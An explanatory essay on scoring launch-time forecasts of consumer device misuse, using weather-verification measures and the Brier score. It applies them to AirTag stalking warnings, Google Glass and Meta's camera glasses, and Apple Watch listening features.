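# How well the misuse of consumer AI devices can be forecast at launch

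## What is a forecast of device misuse, and how can it be scored?

A forecast of device misuse is a prediction, made before evidence is available, of how people will use a consumer product to harm others. Makers rely on these forecasts to decide which safeguards to build. Journalists, security researchers and campaigners also publish them, mostly in the weeks around a product's release. Item trackers, camera glasses, drones, connected home devices and generative AI all drew such warnings, and AI agents and AI wearables draw them now. It is hard to establish whether the warnings came true, because few of the people who gave them specified what would count as being wrong.

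A *launch forecast* is any dated statement about a product's misuse made before release or within weeks of it. A recent candidate is *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026), in which Cox describes wearing a test version over a long weekend shortly before release. Apple announced two features for its newest watches in September 2026. Live Rewind gives the wearer a transcript of the last 15 seconds of nearby speech when they double-press a button. Siri Recap picks up talk throughout the day and turns it into AI-written summaries.

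Cox gave no date for the prediction in that headline and no threshold for how many people must use the features, so whether it comes true depends on how it is read. Taken literally, it is false and will stay false, because not everyone owns a watch, but on a loose reading it comes true as soon as a few thousand people switch the features on. The body of the article makes a weaker claim, that the features "may usher in" an age without passing remarks, or at least one with less room for them, and no observation can contradict a "may". These gaps don't make it a bad article, since Cox was reporting a test that turned up things Apple's documentation would not lead anyone to expect. But a reader who wants to know in 2028 whether Cox was right will have to choose a date and a threshold.

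### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

Misuse is the use of a product to harm someone, contrary to its maker's stated purpose. Most of what Cox found falls outside that definition. In a café, the watch summarised a chat with a barista who didn't know it was running. The feature did what Apple built it to do and Cox meant no harm, so any harm to the barista would come from ordinary use. The watch also summarised a therapy session of Cox's partner and parts of a phone call in another room, although, according to Apple's documentation, Siri Recap prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in. Those summaries are closer to a malfunction. It would be misuse if a jealous husband left his watch on the bedside table to get a summary of his wife's therapy session, even though the summary might be identical to one recorded by accident.

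Malfunctions range from dangerous to silly. *Don't buy AI smart glasses, warns Dutch privacy watchdog* (Barlow, 2026) reports on a pair of glasses that falsely claimed, during a medical emergency, that an ambulance was on its way. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a reviewer's watch that summarised TikTok videos as if they were events in her life. Neither case involved misuse. A maker can find faults like these by testing the device, whereas misuse depends on what people want to do with it, and laboratory tests don't include users with motives such as jealousy of a spouse.

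A weakness of this definition is that it relies on the maker's stated purpose. Apple presents the watch features as an aid to memory, but a manager who records every conversation with an employee to use against the employee later can also call that an aid to memory. A maker that states its purpose broadly enough can exclude much misuse from the definition, though not stalking or blackmail.

A *dual-use device* is a product whose ordinary functions are also useful to people who want to do harm. Nearly every recorder qualifies, so knowing that the watch is dual-use does little to help predict how much harm to expect. A *bystander* is someone affected by a device they neither own nor use. During launch week, Whittaker (2026) interviewed Em, a privacy technologist, for *Watch what you say*. Em described a trend of gadgets that collect information from "people who aren't wearing or buying these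 gadgets themselves".

### The five elements of a forecast

When Apple released its AirTag tracker in 2021, people gave warnings such as "This will be used for stalking." That sentence names a harm but doesn't specify whether the stalkers will be strangers or former partners, whether there will be dozens or tens of thousands of them, when the cases will start, or whether the product's safeguards will stop them. These details matter to anyone who has to act on the warning. For example, a maker can put some trust in an alert on the victim's phone if it expects strangers to plant the device, but not if it expects the stalker to be a husband who knows his wife's passcode.

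A checkable forecast has five elements. The examples below use an invented product, a lapel pin that shows a small light while it records nearby conversation.

| Element | What the forecaster has to state | Example for the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | What happens to the victim | Secret recording of private talk |
| Who does it to whom | The relationship between them | People record current or former partners |
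| Scale | A number, and a number of devices to set it against | 5 to 50 police reports per 100,000 pins in use |
| Timing | A date or a deadline | Within twelve months of release |
| Safeguards | Which ones hold and which fail | Most offenders cover the light, and it stops few of them |

The last row involves forecasts by the makers themselves, because each safeguard rests on a guess about who will attack what. Glenn Fleishman reviewed Apple's guesses in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026). The features are opt-in. The watch processes sound in a sealed-off part of the chip and then discards it, and Siri Recap deletes its summaries after seven days unless the wearer saves them. These measures protect the wearer's data from Apple, hackers and thieves, but they do much less for people nearby, such as the barista. According to Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s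 from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue that it is listening. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the same general complaint to Whittaker. Cox's weekend with a beta version also shows that the filter for other people's conversations lets some through, though one tester's experience is not enough to show how often.

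### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather forecasters have long had a vocabulary for checking predictions. In its guide to the subject, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls an event a *hit* if it was forecast and happened, a *miss* if it happened but was not forecast, and a *false alarm* if it was forecast but did not happen. A *correct negative* is an event that was not forecast and did not happen.

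CAWCR illustrates these with an invented year of daily rain forecasts: 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct negatives. The hit rate is the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, 82 of 105, or 0.78. The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that were wrong, 38 of 120, or 0.32.

Now suppose another forecaster predicts rain every day of that year. All 105 rainy days become hits, so there are no misses and the hit rate is 1. But the false alarm ratio rises to 260 out of 365, or 0.71, and the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A list of every conceivable harm has the same problem. Someone who writes at launch that the pin could serve stalkers, blackmailers, burglars, school bullies, spies, insider traders and corrupt policemen may have no misses, but the maker still won't know which safeguard to build first.

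Always predicting that nothing will happen can score well on a different measure, the share of forecasts that are correct. A forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right on 260 days, or 71% of the time, and the rarer the event, the higher this score. The problem is worse for misuse because nobody can count the correct negatives, since there is no limit to the harms that no one predicted and that never happened. CAWCR describes the threat score, which leaves out correct negatives and divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The forecasts in the rain example score 82 out of 143, or 0.57.

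Over-warning is still sometimes the right policy. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, which forecasters may deliberately predict too often because missing it is so much worse than a false alarm. This reasoning suits a maker's internal checklist better than a published prediction, which readers have to use to decide how worried to be. A forecast can also be accurate but useless, such as CAWCR's example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, or a prediction that somebody will use a new camera to film a stranger.

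### Scoring with probabilities

Hits and false alarms treat every forecast as a flat yes or no. A forecaster who gives odds should get more credit for being nearly sure and right than for being half sure and right. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that does this. In the form now in common use for yes-or-no questions it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

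Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, included the errors for both "rain" and "no rain" in his sum, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are double the modern ones.

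Two hypothetical forecasters answer four questions about the lapel pin, all concerning the first twelve months after its release in a single country. One wrote at launch that the pin "raises serious concerns about surveillance, abuse and crime" and, when pressed for numbers, answers "more likely than not", or 60%, to every question. The other thinks about each question separately.

| Question | Outcome | Vague forecaster | Squared error | Specific forecaster | Squared error |
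|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prosecutors charge anyone with using the pin to record a partner secretly? | Yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Will the privacy regulator receive more than 500 complaints about the pin? | No (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Will anyone publish a working way to disable the recording light? | Yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Will a court convict anyone of using the pin to steal spoken bank details? | No (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
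| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.26** | | **0.105** |

A year later, a newspaper could fairly report that both forecasters had warned about secret recording, but their scores are far apart. The vague forecaster did slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The specific forecaster did much better, despite leaning toward the wrong answer on the complaints. Had the specific forecaster put 100% on the complaints, that answer would have scored 1, the worst possible, and raised the average to 0.265, slightly worse than the vague forecaster's.

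Shading a forecast for safety does not improve the expected score either. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only (q − p)² depends on the announcement, and it is zero only when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by announcing p. Brier added that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

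A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. For a new device, the equivalent of that flat 30% is a reference-class estimate, a starting figure from the record of comparable products. Four questions are too few to tell skill from luck, and warnings like Cox's contain no probabilities, so forecasts about past products have to be judged mainly by the five elements.

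### What distorts the comparison

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to judge it more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After a run of stalking cases, one sentence in an old product review can seem prophetic, while readers forget the review's other worries. Researchers can reduce this bias by recording every worry in each dated warning before looking up the outcomes, but this only partly helps those who already know some outcomes from the news.

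A warning can be a self-defeating forecast if it prevents the harm it predicts. As Rijo reported, Apple bars under-18s from the two watch features. Suppose that by 2028 nobody has found a case of pupils recording classmates with them. A critic who had predicted such cases would seem to have raised a false alarm, even though the age limit may have prevented them. Crediting the critic with preventing them would require evidence that the warning led to the limit. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, predicting what will happen if the maker ships the product without an age limit.

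Warnings may also reduce misuse by reducing sales. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) described privacy fears that could slow the adoption of AI devices, and fewer owners means fewer potential abusers. Some products fail before anyone can test the warnings about them. If the invented pin sells 8,000 units and the company then shuts down, an absence of stalking cases is almost no evidence of how many there would have been with 8 million pins, so the forecast should be scored as "untested".

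A count of misuse reports means little without the number of devices in use. Cox noted that Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, but only a fraction of them can run the new features. Suppose there were 50 reports of misuse in the first year. That would be one report per 5.6 million watches shipped. If 5 million watches can run the features, it would be one per 100,000, and if only a fifth of their owners switch the features on, one per 20,000. The 5 million and the one-fifth are invented because outsiders seldom have the real figures.

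The count of reports is unreliable too. Bystanders cannot report a recording they do not know about, so the best-hidden misuse is the least likely to be reported. News coverage can also make reports rise while misuse stays level, because victims learn what to look for and police learn how to record it. CAWCR observes that weather forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, and can safely do so when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Forecasters of misuse cannot assume that the errors in their counts are that small.

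### Foreseen, unforeseen and unforeseeable

A forecast also has to arrive while somebody can still act on it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this seldom happens. While a technology can still be controlled easily, people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. His example was the motor car, which was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could anticipate leaded petrol or polluted air, and is very hard to change now.

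Collingridge concluded that people should stop trying to predict and prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that following this advice still requires prediction. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also thought the dilemma was too stark, because effects can be partly predictable. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the car.

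Most consumer devices resemble the electric car. A watch that records conversations is new, but secret recording, jealous spouses and prying employers are not. The control half of the dilemma is worse for hardware than for software. Apple can adjust the Siri Recap filter with a software update, but it cannot add a recording light to watches that people already wear. Forecasts about hardware therefore have to be right earlier than forecasts about software.

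If prediction comes in degrees, a maker's claim that nobody could have known about a harm can be challenged. In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a US computing-research body, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) distinguish unforeseen harms from unforeseeable ones. They argue that many harms were "willfully unforeseen" because a proper analysis would have found them, but companies reward staff for shipping features and nobody did the analysis. The communities a product affects often easily see harms that its designers miss because they seldom encounter them. Other harms arise because the world changes around a product. MS-DOS, the operating system on IBM's early personal computers, was meant for one person using an isolated machine, and networks later exposed it to risks its design had not allowed for.

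The distinction that Bliss and colleagues draw also applies to misuse, even though they assume that few harms from technology are deliberate and misuse involves someone who means to do harm. The best evidence for applying it is a dated warning. If an outsider with no access to the company's plans wrote before release who would do what to whom, the harm was foreseeable, whatever the maker says afterwards. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that a harm was unforeseeable, because the people best placed to see it coming may never have been consulted.

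## Was stalking with item trackers foreseen?

The AirTag is a coin-like disc that people attach to keys or luggage so they can find lost items with an iPhone. Apple announced it on 20 April 2021 and put it on sale ten days later for $29. By then, domestic violence advocates had publicly explained how an abuser could use one to follow a partner.

### How a tag finds its owner

An AirTag has no satellite receiver or internet connection, so it relies on nearby Apple devices to report its location, as *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) explains. While the tag is within Bluetooth range of its owner's iPhone, the two stay connected and no other device can report where it is. Once the tag is out of range, it broadcasts a short-range signal containing an encryption key. Any nearby Apple device picks up the signal, works out its own position, encrypts that position and uploads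 it to Apple's servers. The owner's phone then downloads and decrypts the report.

Apple cannot read AirTags' locations, as its executives explained in an interview excerpted in The Loop's *The Apple AirTag interview* (2021). The encryption that hides them protects ordinary owners, but it also prevents Apple from searching its servers for tags that seem to be following someone other than their owner, so a person or device near the victim has to detect the tag.

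Tile, a rival tracker on sale since 2012, works in much the same way, but only phones with the Tile app relay its signal. Apple's network included almost every iPhone by default and, according to Apple (2021), was approaching a billion devices. WIRED's May 2021 opinion piece *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers* put Tile's users in the "tens of thousands". That is surely too low, since Heinrich and colleagues report that Tile sold over 40 million trackers worldwide, but Apple's network was still far larger.

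The gap matters because the denser network gives a stalker something close to a record of the victim's day instead of occasional location reports. In a rough calculation, if a share f of passers-by carry a phone that can relay the signal, the chance that at least one of n passers-by does so is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at one half, roughly the iPhone's share in the United States, the chance of a location report is 97% after five passers-by. If only one person in 200 has the right app (an invented figure), the chance is 2.5% after five passers-by and 22% after fifty.

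Beyond a certain density, adding devices to a tag's network does little to improve tracking. Samsung's network has about 200 million phones, but in the field tests in *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023), its SmartTag performed about as well as the AirTag. Either tag could reveal half of a victim's movements to within 10 metres after an hour's delay. Following someone live was harder, because it usually took at least ten minutes to place them within 100 metres.

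### The Tile precedent

People had already used trackers for stalking. Willey (2018), in *Houston woman says ex used 'Tile' device to stalk her repeatedly*, reports that in April 2016 a former Texas beauty queen said a man had stalked her with a Tile placed in her purse. The Houston woman in the headline found a Tile in her car's console after an ex kept turning up at restaurants, at houses and once on an out-of-town trip. She found it in March 2017, according to ABC13's report on the class action she later led against Tile. Even Tile's sparse network was good enough for a persistent stalker. Her complaint, as summarised by Daily Dot, alleges that the ex requested the tracker's location from Tile's servers 16,385 times between the break-up and the discovery.

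Advocates had heard about location stalking before AirTags existed. VICE's *Police Records Show Women Are Being Stalked With Apple AirTags*, published in April 2022, quotes Mary Beth Becker-Lauth of the non-profit Women's Advocates, who called it "as old as GPS technology itself". Tracking someone with an AirTag takes no special technical skill, but until fairly recently, she said, the women who came to her programme while being tracked had a stalker who worked in IT or was very good with technology.

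### What Apple and its critics said in spring 2021

Apple had considered the risk of stalking before the critics wrote about it. Its launch announcement lists features meant to "discourage unwanted tracking". An iPhone would notify its user if an unknown AirTag kept travelling with them. To alert people without an iPhone, a tag that had been away from its owner for long enough would play a sound when somebody moved it.

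The phone notification came when the person arrived at a place they often visited, such as home, whereas the tag made its sound after three days, as BGR reported. Some later accounts confuse the two warnings. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied*, from spring 2026, repeats a statement from the lawsuits that tags originally sent victims no notification until 72 hours had passed, but only the sound took that long. This confusion hides the greater risk to Android users, who could hear nothing for three days, while an iPhone user might get a warning on the first evening.

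The National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US advocacy group, raised objections to AirTags in *Experts detail how Apple AirTags can be used by an abuser* (Wilson, 2021), a Fast Company article online by 30 April. Input's *Apple hasn’t done enough to prevent stalking and abuse with its AirTags* sets them out. Android users would get no notification, so a stalker could learn their home address before they knew about the tag. The tag would play a sound only after three days away from its owner's phone, so if the victim lived with the abuser, the count would restart every evening and the sound might never play. Corbin Streett, a technology safety specialist at the network, suggested that Apple could have worked with Google on a shared standard.

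Axbom, a designer writing in launch week, cited the Houston case and found further gaps in Apple's documentation. An abuser could turn off the alerts on a partner's phone. Many people would not understand a message about an "item" moving with them, and some would dismiss it. Axbom also asked whether Apple had worked with women's shelters on the wording.

Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested the safeguards by letting a colleague slip an AirTag into his bag and follow him for a week. MacRumors' *AirTag Anti-Stalking Measures 'Just Aren't Sufficient' Says Washington Post Report* (2021) gives the results, published on 5 May. The colleague received a new position every few minutes, accurate to about half a block, and Fowler's exact address when he was at home. Fowler's iPhone warned him. After three days the tag also chirped for 15 seconds at about 60 decibels, then fell silent for several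 hours. Pressing on its top easily muffled the sound. Fowler said in CBS News' *Apple AirTags "terrifyingly good" at tracking stuff* that Apple's involvement meant "a whole other scale" because the tags could use a billion devices.

Kaiann Drance, an Apple vice president, told Fowler that the safeguards were a "strong set of proactive deterrents" and that Apple could adjust their timing. She declined to say whether Apple had consulted domestic abuse experts while designing the tag.

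### What happened

The first systematic evidence came from police records. VICE asked dozens of the largest US police departments for every report from a recent eight-month period that mentioned AirTags, and eight supplied a total of 150 reports. In 50 of them, women had called the police because they had received notifications that somebody else's AirTag was tracking them. Of those women, 25 could name a man they strongly suspected, such as an ex-partner, a husband or a boss. Only one of the 150 reports came from a man who suspected an ex-girlfriend. Fewer than half of the reports were about thefts and robberies.

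The security expert Schneier, in *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported*, called VICE's work the first "vaguely scientific survey" of the problem. That is about right, because eight departments that happened to answer cannot support a national estimate, and the method leaves out every woman who never learned about the tag. The records are better evidence of who the stalkers were. VICE found no evidence that strangers were tagging women for sex trafficking, a fear that TikTok videos had spread and some police forces had repeated.

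Later figures are larger but no easier to interpret. According to the lawsuits, Apple received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024. A report is not a confirmed case, and there is no public count of tags in use to compare the total with. Heinrich and colleagues surveyed 5,253 people in their 2024 study, and 222 (4.2%) said someone had used a tracker to stalk them. Most respondents came from AirGuard, the researchers' own app for detecting trackers, and people who install such an app are more likely than others to have been stalked. The same paper cites at least three cases in which the tracking ended in the victim's death.

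Two years before that survey, Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick had written the AirGuard app because Apple's protection left out billions of Android users (*AirGuard*, 2022). Android phones have since gained their own alerts. Gerhardt, Fassl and their colleagues tested these in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (2025), a study for the USENIX Security conference. They gave an active AirTag to 50 people, half with iPhones and half with compatible Android phones. All 25 iPhones showed the warning, but only 14 of the 25 Android phones did, although the researchers had made sure that every phone could show it and had settings that allowed it. The sample is small. Even if one in ten iPhones failed to show the warning, a test of 25 would find no failures about 7% of the time.

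Most of the warnings arrived after the person being tracked had reached home. Apple and Google delayed the warnings to avoid false alarms from the many tags that people pass in a day, but by the time a warning arrives, the stalker may know the person's address. The domestic violence network had described this danger for Android users, and it turned out to affect iPhone users too.

In a second experiment, 19 people carried a disguised AirTag, believing the study was about activity tracking. Some did not understand the warning. One talked about switching off the phone for protection, which does not affect the tag. When the researchers asked participants to find a tag hidden in the boot of a car, many struggled to hear it.

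### What prompted each change

Apple's first change, in June 2021, was to cut the delay before the sound played from three days to between 8 and 24 hours. Fowler and the advocates had all criticized the three-day delay, which probably influenced the decision, although Apple had said from the start that it might shorten the delay.

In December 2021 Apple released Tracker Detect, an Android app. The WIRED piece had described an Android app that alerts people as the most important step Apple could take, but Tracker Detect only scanned when the user started a scan. Heinrich and colleagues found that users also had to wait ten minutes before they could start one. To get any protection, victims had to suspect a tag, know that the app existed and install it.

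According to *Apple to increase the privacy of AirTags after stalking reports* (Gurman, 2022), Apple announced a third set of changes in February 2022 after several people reported that stalkers had tracked them. VICE also connects the changes to a New York Times experiment. *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (Apple, 2022) attributes the changes to the company's own evaluations and its talks with safety groups and the police. New owners would see a warning that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places. Apple also planned earlier phone notifications, louder tones and an on-screen alert to accompany the sound, in case someone had tampered with the speaker.

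The shared standard that Streett had suggested took longest. Apple and Google finished the specification in December 2023, and Apple says the alerts launched on both iPhone and Android on 13 May 2024. That was three years after the tag went on sale, even though the alerts needed only new software. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits now complain that notifications take four to eight hours to arrive.

The speaker remains a weak point in AirTags, and sellers on eBay offer tags that make no sound. On 30 September 2026 the accessory maker ElevationLab announced a $9.99 device that pierces the speaker and leaves the rest of the tag working. Glenn Fleishman objected in Six Colors that it would help stalkers, and the company withdrew it on 13 October (Mendes, 2026, *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*). Fleishman's warning is close to a self-defeating forecast, one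 that prevents the harm it predicts, but silent tags were already on sale, so the withdrawal probably prevented little stalking.

### Did AirTags only make an old problem visible?

Tile had no automatic alerts in 2016, so nobody knows how many of its trackers were used for stalking without the victim noticing. Apple launched the AirTag with alerts and a great deal of publicity. On this view, the number of police reports in 2022 depended more on detection and public attention than on how much misuse there was.

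There is good evidence that alerts prompted some of the reports. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told VICE that the large number of reports meant the alerts were "finally working", and that an alert gives victims something solid to show the police. Some callers in the VICE records had received a notification but could not find a tag, and mentioned warnings they had heard on the news. Police in Dearborn, Michigan, saw reports rise in January 2022 but cautioned that some probably came from tags that happened to be nearby.

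The rest of the records describe stalking that press coverage of AirTags does not explain. One man admitted planting a tag to find out whether his ex was "cheating". A woman said her ex had slashed her tyres and left an AirTag in the car, and several women had noticed a man turning up wherever they went.

None of these figures can show whether the AirTag increased the total amount of stalking, because some of these men might otherwise have bought a GPS tracker. Becker-Lauth's memory of technically skilled stalkers suggests that cheap, simple tags brought in new offenders, but it is one advocate's impression. Surveying comparable groups about tracking of every kind, before and after 2021, would be a better test. The alerts also distort the count in both directions, since they make AirTags more noticeable than other trackers but miss many of the tags that follow Android users.

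### The lawsuits

Two women sued Apple in federal court in San Francisco in December 2022, as MacRumors' *Apple Sued by Women After Exes Use AirTags to Stalk Them* (2022) reported. The case, Hughes v. Apple, grew to dozens of plaintiffs. At a hearing on Apple's motion to dismiss, Judge Vince Chhabria said that when Apple announced the AirTag, "lots of people were screaming from the rooftops". The Record's *In AirTags stalking lawsuit, federal judge says Apple likely negligent* reports that he called this view tentative and was relying on the plaintiffs' allegations, so he had not found as fact that Apple should have foreseen the stalking. He denied the motion in March 2024, according to AP News' *Judge denies Apple's attempt to dismiss a class-action lawsuit over AirTag stalking* (2024).

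In March 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to certify three nationwide classes of victims, as Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reported. State laws and the facts of each stalking differ. Victims then had to sue individually, and more than 30 had done so by May.

The new suits quote internal Apple documents that emerged in Hughes, in extracts chosen by the plaintiffs. According to the plaintiffs, Apple knew that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". Apple had said something similar in public, describing the features as ones that "discourage" tracking, and Drance had called them deterrents. The other quotation is more damaging, because in it Apple acknowledges that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its policy on unwanted tracking before the tag went on sale, a subject Drance would not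 discuss in May 2021.

Apple's public defence is that it built the first system to warn people of unwanted tracking, that it helps the police identify offenders, and that misuse is "rare". It made the last claim in February 2022 without giving a figure, so even 40,000 reports do not clearly contradict it. Fowler, one of Apple's sharpest critics, agreed that it had done more to prevent stalking than competitors such as Tile. The plaintiffs' lawyer conceded in court that Apple had since made many fixes.

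More suits followed in the autumn of 2026. An Oregon woman alleges that an ex-boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She says she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). If she is right, the success of 25 iPhones is weak evidence that the warnings are reliable. A Louisiana woman alleges that an unknown person tracked her, according to her law firm's press release (Bradley/Grombacher, *Lawsuit Filed Against Apple Alleging AirTag Design Enabled Covert Tracking*, 2026). An October suit concerns alerts that anyone with the iPhone's passcode can switch off (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026). Axbom had described nearly the same weakness in launch week.

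### Scoring the warnings

The table scores the critics' warnings of April and May 2021 taken together.

| Element | What the critics said | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Secret tracking that could lead to violence | Police reports of tracking, threats and assaults; at least three deaths involving Bluetooth trackers | Hit |
| Who does it to whom | Abusers track current or former partners | Most suspects named in the VICE records fit | Hit |
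| Scale | Far larger than with Tile, with no number | More than 40,000 reports to Apple; no comparable count for Tile | Cannot be scored |
| Timing | No date | Police reports within a year | Cannot be scored |
| Safeguards | They fail Android users and people who live with the stalker; the sound is weak and the alerts confusing | Tests confirmed the Android gap, the weak sound and the confusion; nobody has counted cases in shared homes | Mostly a hit |

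The first two correct predictions were easy to make because the Tile cases were public and advocates already knew that most stalking victims know their stalker. But neither Axbom nor the WIRED piece mentioned car thieves, who later used trackers to find where valuable cars were parked.

The predictions about safeguards were harder to make and more useful to Apple, though not perfect. The WIRED piece told iPhone users to look through a settings menu for unfamiliar tags, which understated the value of the automatic notification that later led dozens of women to go to the police. But the advocates and Axbom identified the main gaps within days of the announcement, mostly by asking what would happen to a victim who had an Android phone or lived with the stalker. Apple could have asked them the same questions before it shipped the tag.

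## Did the warnings about camera glasses come true?

Critics of the AirTag could check their predictions against police reports within a year, but people who warned about camera glasses in 2013 had to wait more than a decade. The product that worried them, Google Glass, hardly sold, and the glasses that eventually sold in the millions came from Meta, formerly Facebook. The main worry throughout was that a wearer could film people without their knowledge.

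### Google Glass

Glass was a small computer worn like spectacles, with a camera, a microphone and a tiny display. *Google Glass and Privacy*, a web page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, explains that someone filming with a phone has to hold it up, while a Glass wearer could start recording with a tap or a word. One developer had already written an app that took a picture when the wearer winked.

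EPIC's most specific prediction was that Glass would let "stalkers, harassers, and creeps" take invasive pictures of women in public without their knowledge, and that these pictures could then spread online, as phone pictures already did on some web forums. It also expected later products to record constantly and apps to match the faces of passers-by to their Facebook profiles, and it warned that an abuser might find a woman who had fled by spotting her in a location-tagged photo. The page also lists twelve settings where people would not want a camera on them, from pharmacies to beaches. A list that long can easily match some later cases of misuse. But the passage about women specifies the offender, the victim, the act and what happens to the pictures, which is more detail than most launch forecasts give.

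Politicians and regulators mostly asked questions. On 16 May 2013, members of a bipartisan privacy caucus in Congress asked Google how it would protect people who were not using Glass, whether the device could identify faces, and whether a bystander could opt out. By 3 June, Google had announced that it would not approve facial recognition apps for Glass until strong privacy protections were in place. More than thirty privacy officials, including Canada's privacy commissioner, then sent Google eight questions in a letter that EPIC reported on 19 June. Their letter came too late to have prompted the ban. The questions from Congress may have prompted it, although EPIC had been urging US regulators to halt commercial facial recognition since early 2012.

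According to *Don't View Google's Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, consumers showed little interest in Google Glass, a clunky device that many people considered invasive, and Google announced the end of the project two years after its debut. With so few pairs in use, a lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If there were 50,000 pairs and one pair in 100,000 led to a police case each year (both figures are invented), we would expect 0.5 cases a year, and about 61% of years would have none.

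The Week's *Smart glasses* (2026) quotes Anthony Cuthbertson of The Independent, who says privacy concerns made Glass fail. If so, the warnings helped prevent the misuse they predicted. But Glass was also expensive and odd to look at, and nobody knows how many buyers each drawback put off. The effect of the ban on facial recognition apps is also hard to judge, because so few people owned Glass that there would have been little face-matching anyway. The 2013 predictions were still untested when Google gave up on Glass.

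### Ray-Ban Stories and its small light

Facebook and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica launched Ray-Ban Stories on 9 September 2021. The glasses cost $299, took photos and 30-second videos, and looked like ordinary Ray-Bans. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Ray-Ban Stories* (2021), describes them as designed "with privacy in mind". The main protection for bystanders was a light on the frame that came on whenever the wearer took a photo or video. It could work only if bystanders saw it and knew what it meant, and if wearers did not cover or disable it.

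Reviewers tested the recording light at once, and The Week's *Facebook's new smart glasses raise 'about a million concerns' about privacy* collected their findings. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal filmed more than 20 people without their realising. The light was uncovered but hard to see from a distance. Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed News found that she could cover the light and go on filming. Stern's test shows that a wearer could film strangers unnoticed without tampering with the glasses, though it does not measure what share of people would miss the light.

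Facebook said it had consulted privacy experts, including the National Consumers League, a US advocacy group. John Breyault, a vice president of the League, told the Journal that the group had advised Facebook to make the camera stop working if someone concealed the light, or to make it clearer that these were not normal Ray-Bans. Facebook shipped the first version without either change, even though it had heard a specific forecast of how its safeguard would fail. In the AirTag lawsuits, by contrast, the plaintiffs quote Apple as admitting that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before launch.

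European regulators had doubts too. On 17 September the Irish Data Protection Commission (2021) and its Italian counterpart, the Garante, objected that a phone is usually visible to people being filmed, whereas these glasses had only a "very small indicator light". Facebook and Ray-Ban had not shown them comprehensive field tests of the light. The regulators asked the companies to prove that the light worked and to run a public information campaign. The companies told the Garante (2021) that they were ready to start the campaign, and in March 2022 Meta announced one for its EU markets.

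Proof was harder to find. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that the French data protection regulator, CNIL, prepared in June for the authorities of the G7 countries, repeats the complaint about missing field tests, but it draws partly on older documents and warns that some may be out of date. Meta's answers to common questions (2026) mention "significant testing" of the light's brightness and blinking but give no figures.

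### The camera that stops when someone covers the light

The camera shut-off the League had asked for arrived two years late, in 2023, with the second-generation glasses, Ray-Ban Meta. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the camera stops if someone covers the light while taking a photo or video. Meta also made the light blink and enlarged it from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, about five times the area if those figures are diameters. The shut-off works only from the second generation onwards, so first-generation glasses lack it.

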